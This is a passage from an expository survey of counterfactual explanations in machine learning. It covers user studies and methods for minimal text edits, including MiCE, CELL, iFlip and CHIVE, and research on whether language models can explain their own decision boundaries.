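| Feature weights, text | 60 | 63% | 4.08 |
| One counterfactual | 57 | 61% | 3.59, 3.36 |
| Three counterfactuals | 60 | 65% | 4.27, 4.34 |

None of the explanations improved the success rate. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals are useless. Still, 39% of attempts with a single counterfactual failed, which is surprising because copying the counterfactual exactly would have worked every time.

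Forrest and colleagues think the control group did well because most people already know what lenders like, such as a high income and a good credit grade. But those participants didn't know how much to change. Their edited applications scored furthest above the approval threshold, while those of people who saw counterfactuals ended up close to it. The refused applicant probably knows that a higher income would help, but needs the counterfactual to learn that an extra 0.5 would be enough.

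Ending up close to the threshold is weaker evidence of understanding, because someone who copied the counterfactual would end up there too. The task also left out the hardest part of dealing with a real refusal, which is making the changes. Participants could raise an income just by typing a larger number.

### How many changes do people want?

Participants found three counterfactuals more satisfying than one. Methods that offer several tend to score worse on benchmarks that measure distance, because alternatives that differ from one another can't all be the closest. Moreira and colleagues give this as one reason DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input than those from Growing Spheres.

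People may also prefer counterfactuals that change more features than the sparsest ones do. In a series of studies published in 2020, Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm varied the number of features that changed. Participants rated explanations with two or three changes much better than those with one, whereas a benchmark that rewards sparsity would have ranked the single-change explanations higher. But participants did not want long lists either, so this result does not justify the eight or more redundant changes that CLUE and REVISE make.

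### The closest change or a more typical one?

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) compared closest and more plausible counterfactuals in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. Participants played a game in which they chose plants to feed to imaginary aliens and had to learn which combinations worked. Some received the counterfactual closest to their choice, and others received one more typical of the data. The first group learned more, although the two groups did not differ in how they rated the experience.

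One possible reason is that a small change makes it easier to see what the model responds to. If the refused applicant learns that an extra 0.5 of income is enough, they can see that income matters. The prototype search's answer, 0.17 more income and 0.67 more savings, could make savings seem more important.

In *Counterfactual explanations for misclassified images*, Delaney and colleagues (2023) asked people to edit images that a model had misclassified, then compared these edits with counterfactuals from algorithms. People made larger, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class, rather than the smallest edit they could.

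The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. The game measured how well people learned an unfamiliar rule about alien diets. The people who edited images already knew what the objects should look like, and their edits expressed that knowledge rather than the model's decision boundary. People may therefore offer a larger edit as an explanation even when a smaller one would teach them more about the model. Neither study tested people who had been refused something they needed. Such people would have prior knowledge and a reason to care how much effort a change takes.

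### Predicting what people will think

Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, collected ratings of counterfactuals from over 200 people, more than took part in Forrest and colleagues' study. Participants rated each explanation on several qualities, including the feasibility of the changes, trust, completeness and complexity. They also rated their overall satisfaction, so Domnich could analyse how each quality relates to it. Distance and sparsity scores can't provide this information, though ratings don't show whether a person could act on the advice.

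The thesis also proposes a measure called *directional coherence*, which assesses whether each feature moves in the direction that makes the desired outcome more likely. Suppose the refused applicant lowers income by 0.5 and raises savings by 2. The lender's score is then zero, so the change is valid, but the advice to earn less makes no sense. A search for the smallest change would rarely suggest this to the lender's applicants. A search that aims for a real approved applicant could suggest it if that person had a low income and large savings.

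Domnich then trained large language models to predict both the average rating for each explanation and the ratings of individual participants. If the predictions are accurate enough, a developer could use them to screen thousands of counterfactuals without recruiting anyone. But as with the experts' ratings of CEM and MACEM, a high rating doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the classifier, so a method that optimised the predicted ratings could produce explanations that people like but that misrepresent the classifier.

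## 2021 to 2026: minimal edits to text and language models

A gradient search can change an income by a small amount such as 0.4, but to change "good" in a film review it has to substitute a different word, such as "awful". Neural networks turn each word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so gradients exist for text too. But a small step away from the embedding of "good" usually leads to a point that matches no word. Replacing that point with the nearest word may undo the step or produce a sentence that nobody would write.

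There are also too many possible edits to try them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 6.9 million ways to replace one word of a 230-word review and 24 trillion ways to replace two. Martens and Provost kept the search manageable by only deleting words, which leaves broken sentences. Evolutionary search could swap words instead, but most random swaps produce nonsense. Later methods therefore use a language model to generate new words, because it has learned which words fit the context.

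### Measuring an edit

The usual measure of an edit's size is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "The film was good" to "The film was not good" takes one insertion. Changing the original sentence to "I liked this movie" takes four replacements, although the meaning is almost the same.

*MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this distance by the length of the original text, while *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the length of the original or the edited text, whichever is longer. Both subtract the result from 1 to get a closeness score. If 25 entirely new words replace a ten-word text, the first method gives −1.5 and the second gives 0, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

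*Semantic similarity* compares the embeddings of the two whole texts instead. It gives paraphrases a high score, but it also penalises changes of meaning, which a good counterfactual for a film review usually requires.

### MiCE: masking words and filling the gaps

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020), presented at a conference in 2021, describes a method that searches for the smallest share of a text to rewrite to change a classifier's decision. A language model that fills gaps in text, called the editor, does the rewriting. The method needs full access to the classifier because it uses gradients to find the words that most affect the score.

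They first prepare the editor. For each training text, they mask between 20% and 55% of the words, choosing the most influential ones, and put the text's label at the front. The editor learns to restore the missing words, and so learns which words go with which label. The search for a counterfactual then works as follows:

1. Choose a foil and put its label at the front of the text. In the experiments, the foil was the classifier's second most likely class.
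2. Mask a share of the most influential words. The editor writes 15 versions, and the classifier labels each one.
3. Adjust the share by binary search between 0% and 55%. If a version receives the foil's label, try a smaller share. If none does, try a larger one. Stop after four shares.
4. If no version has worked, keep the three with the highest probability for the foil and edit those in the same way, for up to three rounds in total.

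The search tests at most 60 versions in the first round and 180 in each of the next two, or 420 in total. One film review took about 15 seconds. The table shows the results for three classifiers. Fluency is a language model's average error in predicting the words of the edited text, divided by its error on the original, so 1 means the edited text is as predictable as the original.

| Task | Label changed to the foil | Size of edit, as a share of the original's words | Fluency |
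|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six classes | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| Reading comprehension, multiple choice | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

Preparing the editor mainly made the edits smaller. With an unprepared editor, the search still changed the label for 99.5% of the film reviews, but the average edit size grew to 36.0%.

Even a 17.3% edit changes about 40 words in a 230-word review, and some of those changes may be unnecessary. In one example, a letter mentions meeting Ann at the train station, and the classifier answers that she will travel by train. MiCE changed "the train station" to "your home on foot", which changed the answer to "on foot". It also changed "Our town is small" to "Our house is small", which probably made no difference. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit may be enough to change the label, but checking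 every part would take too much computation.

They also compared MiCE's edits with edits that people had made to 76 film reviews. The edits were similar in size, 17.9% for MiCE and 14.9% for people, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. People were trying to change the meaning of the review, while MiCE only had to change the classifier's label.

This difference helped expose a fault in the classifier. In one glowing review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier labelled the review negative. To see whether this was a pattern, Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that had changed at most 5% of the text. When the foil was negative, "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" were among the words that MiCE removed most disproportionately. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the rating regardless of the rest of the review.

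### CELL: when there is no class to flip

A chatbot's output is a whole reply, and almost any edit to the prompt will change some of its words, so "a different prediction" has no obvious meaning. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) uses a scoring function that the user chooses in place of a predicted class. The function compares the reply to the original prompt with the reply to the edited one, and an edit counts as a contrast if the score passes a threshold.

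One scoring function measures how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one, and another measures how much less preferable the new reply is. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother, and the chatbot advises against it. The contradiction score should be high if changing "brother" to "daughter" in the question produces advice to lend the money, and low if the change only makes the reply more polite. Other models produce these scores, so the explanation depends on how accurately those models score replies.

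The method needs only query access to the chatbot. Its simpler version, m-CELL, is greedy:

1. Split the prompt into parts, such as words.
2. Mask each part in turn, use a second language model to fill the gap, and send the edited prompt to the chatbot.
3. Score the replies and keep the edit with the highest score.
4. If the score is below the threshold, edit one of the remaining parts in the same way.

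With one replacement per part, changing three words of a 200-word prompt takes 200 + 199 + 198 = 597 queries. The full version, CELL, works within a fixed budget. Over several rounds, it divides its queries between new edits to the original prompt and further edits to the most promising prompts so far. In the paper's comparison, CELL's queries level off as documents get longer, while m-CELL's keep rising, so the budget makes long prompts practical. But CELL may miss a smaller edit because it doesn't try them all, and the paper doesn't compare the quality of explanations at different budgets.

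### When the same prompt gives different replies

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) therefore explains how often a model's replies have some property, such as being toxic. Its algorithm resembles the 2014 word-removal search that Provost helped develop, but it masks parts of the prompt instead of deleting them. It runs each masked prompt several times, scores the replies with a classifier, and checks whether their combined score has fallen below a threshold.

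In one example, the researchers gave GPT-2, an old language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, although many stories were still negative. The word therefore explains the negative average but not every negative story.

With few runs, a word can look like an explanation by chance. To explain why models wrote right-leaning articles from certain headlines, Goethals and colleagues ran each masked headline ten times and looked for words whose removal left fewer than five right-leaning articles. Suppose a headline leads to such an article 60% of the time and none of its words affects that rate. After any one word is removed, ten runs will still give fewer than five right-leaning articles about 17% of the time. If the headline has ten words, the chance that at least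 one looks like an explanation is about 84%. If the rate is 80%, that chance is about 6%. Some of the explanations they found, which averaged barely more than one word, may therefore be noise. They used 100 runs for toxicity, which was much rarer.

### Asking a model what would have changed its own decision

Someone could skip the search and ask the language model for a counterfactual to its own decision, called a *self-generated counterfactual explanation*. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such counterfactuals are valid and as small as possible.

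It is normally impractical to find the smallest edit to a text, so they used tables with only two to four features and wrote each row as a description. One task was to predict from a house's area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The others were to predict income and heart disease. Each data set contained every combination of the allowed values, between 1,600 and 1,936 in all. The experiment went as follows:

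1. Ask the model for a prediction on every row, which reveals its whole decision boundary.
2. For each row, ask it to revise the description so that it would have made the opposite prediction.
3. Give it the revised description in a new conversation and check whether the prediction changes.
4. Compare the size of the revision with the distance to the closest row that really has the opposite prediction.

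They measured distance by dividing each feature's change by its range, then averaging across the four features. Bedrooms ranged from one to five, so adding one bedroom changes that feature by ¼ of its range and gives a distance of ¼ ÷ 4 = 0.0625 if nothing else changes. The *excess distance* is how much larger the model's change was than necessary. It ranges from 0 to 1, and they averaged it over valid answers only.

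They tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, with two prompts. One asked for any counterfactual, and the other asked for the smallest edit and explained how they would measure it. On the income data, the models' average validity was 97% with the first prompt and 36% with the second. The table shows the excess distance for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, and how often it gave a closest counterfactual.

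| Data | Any counterfactual: excess distance, exact matches | Smallest edit: excess distance, exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16, 4.3% | 0.02, 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42, 0% | 0.01, 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50, 0% | 0.02, 17.5% |

With the first prompt, all of o3's answers were valid, but many were useless. When it had to make a house expensive enough, it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. With the second prompt, only about 40% of its answers were valid, but those were close to the smallest possible change. No model named a closest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any data set.

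If a language model made the lender's decisions, the first kind of answer to a refused applicant might be to raise both income and savings to 3. The second might be an income of 0.6, which is worse for an applicant who acts on it without checking, because they would be refused again.

Mayne and colleagues found that unstable predictions did not cause the invalid answers, since 91.4% of those they retested, from Llama on the income data, stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task. Arithmetic was not the main problem for the reasoning models either, as o3 always picked the closest of four houses in a separate test. But 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning traces contained no attempt to predict the model's own response to a revised description. Telling the model to make this prediction raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

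A search algorithm can query the model instead of predicting its response. A model answering in a single conversation can't check its predictions this way unless someone gives it a way to.

### Newer attempts at self-explanation

Larger models are much more likely to produce valid edits. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own predictions would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits mostly stayed close to the original texts. But nobody knew the smallest edits that would have worked, so the study doesn't show whether larger models avoid the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found.

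Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the changes fell inside passages that people had marked as evidence. Telling a model to identify the key evidence before editing raised this share and made the edits smaller, but fewer of them changed the prediction. The explanations looked more sensible to people but described the model less accurately.

MACRO trains models to balance the validity of counterfactuals against the size of the edits. For each text, the model writes several counterfactuals. A score rewards a change to the desired label and a clear margin between the labels, and penalises long edits. Training makes the best-scoring counterfactual more likely and the worst less likely. Wang and colleagues tested this on four models in seven languages. On average, validity rose by 12.55% relative to step-by-step prompting, and similarity to the original also rose slightly. For Qwen3-8B,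 the share of edits that changed the prediction rose from 61% to 70% on one data set and from 50% to 64% on the other, so about a third still failed. When they removed the penalty for long edits, validity rose further but the edits became far too large, so training had improved the trade-off between validity and size without eliminating it.

Training also changes the model whose decisions are being explained. *MACRO* reports that performance on the original tasks held up, but a model can keep the same accuracy while changing some individual decisions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own behaviour made them much better at it but also changed the behaviour.

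Explanations in ordinary prose have done better on an easier test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They showed other models one of a model's decisions and asked them to predict its decision on a similar input. The predictors made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they also saw the model's own explanation, but 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

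This test required the explanations to be informative about nearby inputs, but not to locate the decision boundary. None of these 2026 studies repeated the 2025 measurement of excess distance on the newest models, so it is unclear how much those models have improved at finding the smallest change.

### Language models as the search engine

Language models are more reliable when they propose edits and a program checks them. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text, and the program runs the classifier being explained on the result. If the label hasn't changed to the target, the language model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or the language model's own written criticism of its edit. The loop stops at the first success, because further changes could undo it. With written criticism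 as feedback, five rounds of refinement take six queries to the classifier, compared with up to 420 for MiCE.

The table shows results with Qwen3-32B as the editor and a classifier based on BERT, an older language model. Each cell gives the share of labels that changed, then the edited text's semantic similarity to the original.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt (FIZLE) | 68%, 0.90 | 16%, 0.86 |
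| Influential words in the prompt (CGG) | 86%, 0.88 | 36%, 0.70 |
| Repeated self-reflection (Causal What-Ifs) | 85%, 0.82 | 44%, 0.57 |
| iFlip with written criticism | 98%, 0.88 | 73%, 0.54 |

On film reviews, iFlip changed more labels than the other methods with little or no loss of similarity. On news topics, it changed much more of the meaning. This is partly unavoidable, because turning a sports story into a business story requires a new subject, but iFlip also has no step that removes unnecessary changes once the label has changed.

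*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to open-ended behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, uses a language model (usually Claude Opus 4.6) to look for something unexpected in another model's replies, propose a possible cause, edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation involves 5 to 15 edits and costs about $1 to $2.

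In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 replies, it stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 replies. CHIVE looks for an informative edit rather than the smallest one, so it doesn't guarantee minimality the way exact solvers do for simpler models.

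Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of such experiments to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models did substantially better than models without this training, even on prompts from a new source. But the researchers note that the prediction is not useful in itself, because anyone who can query the model can run the edited prompt.
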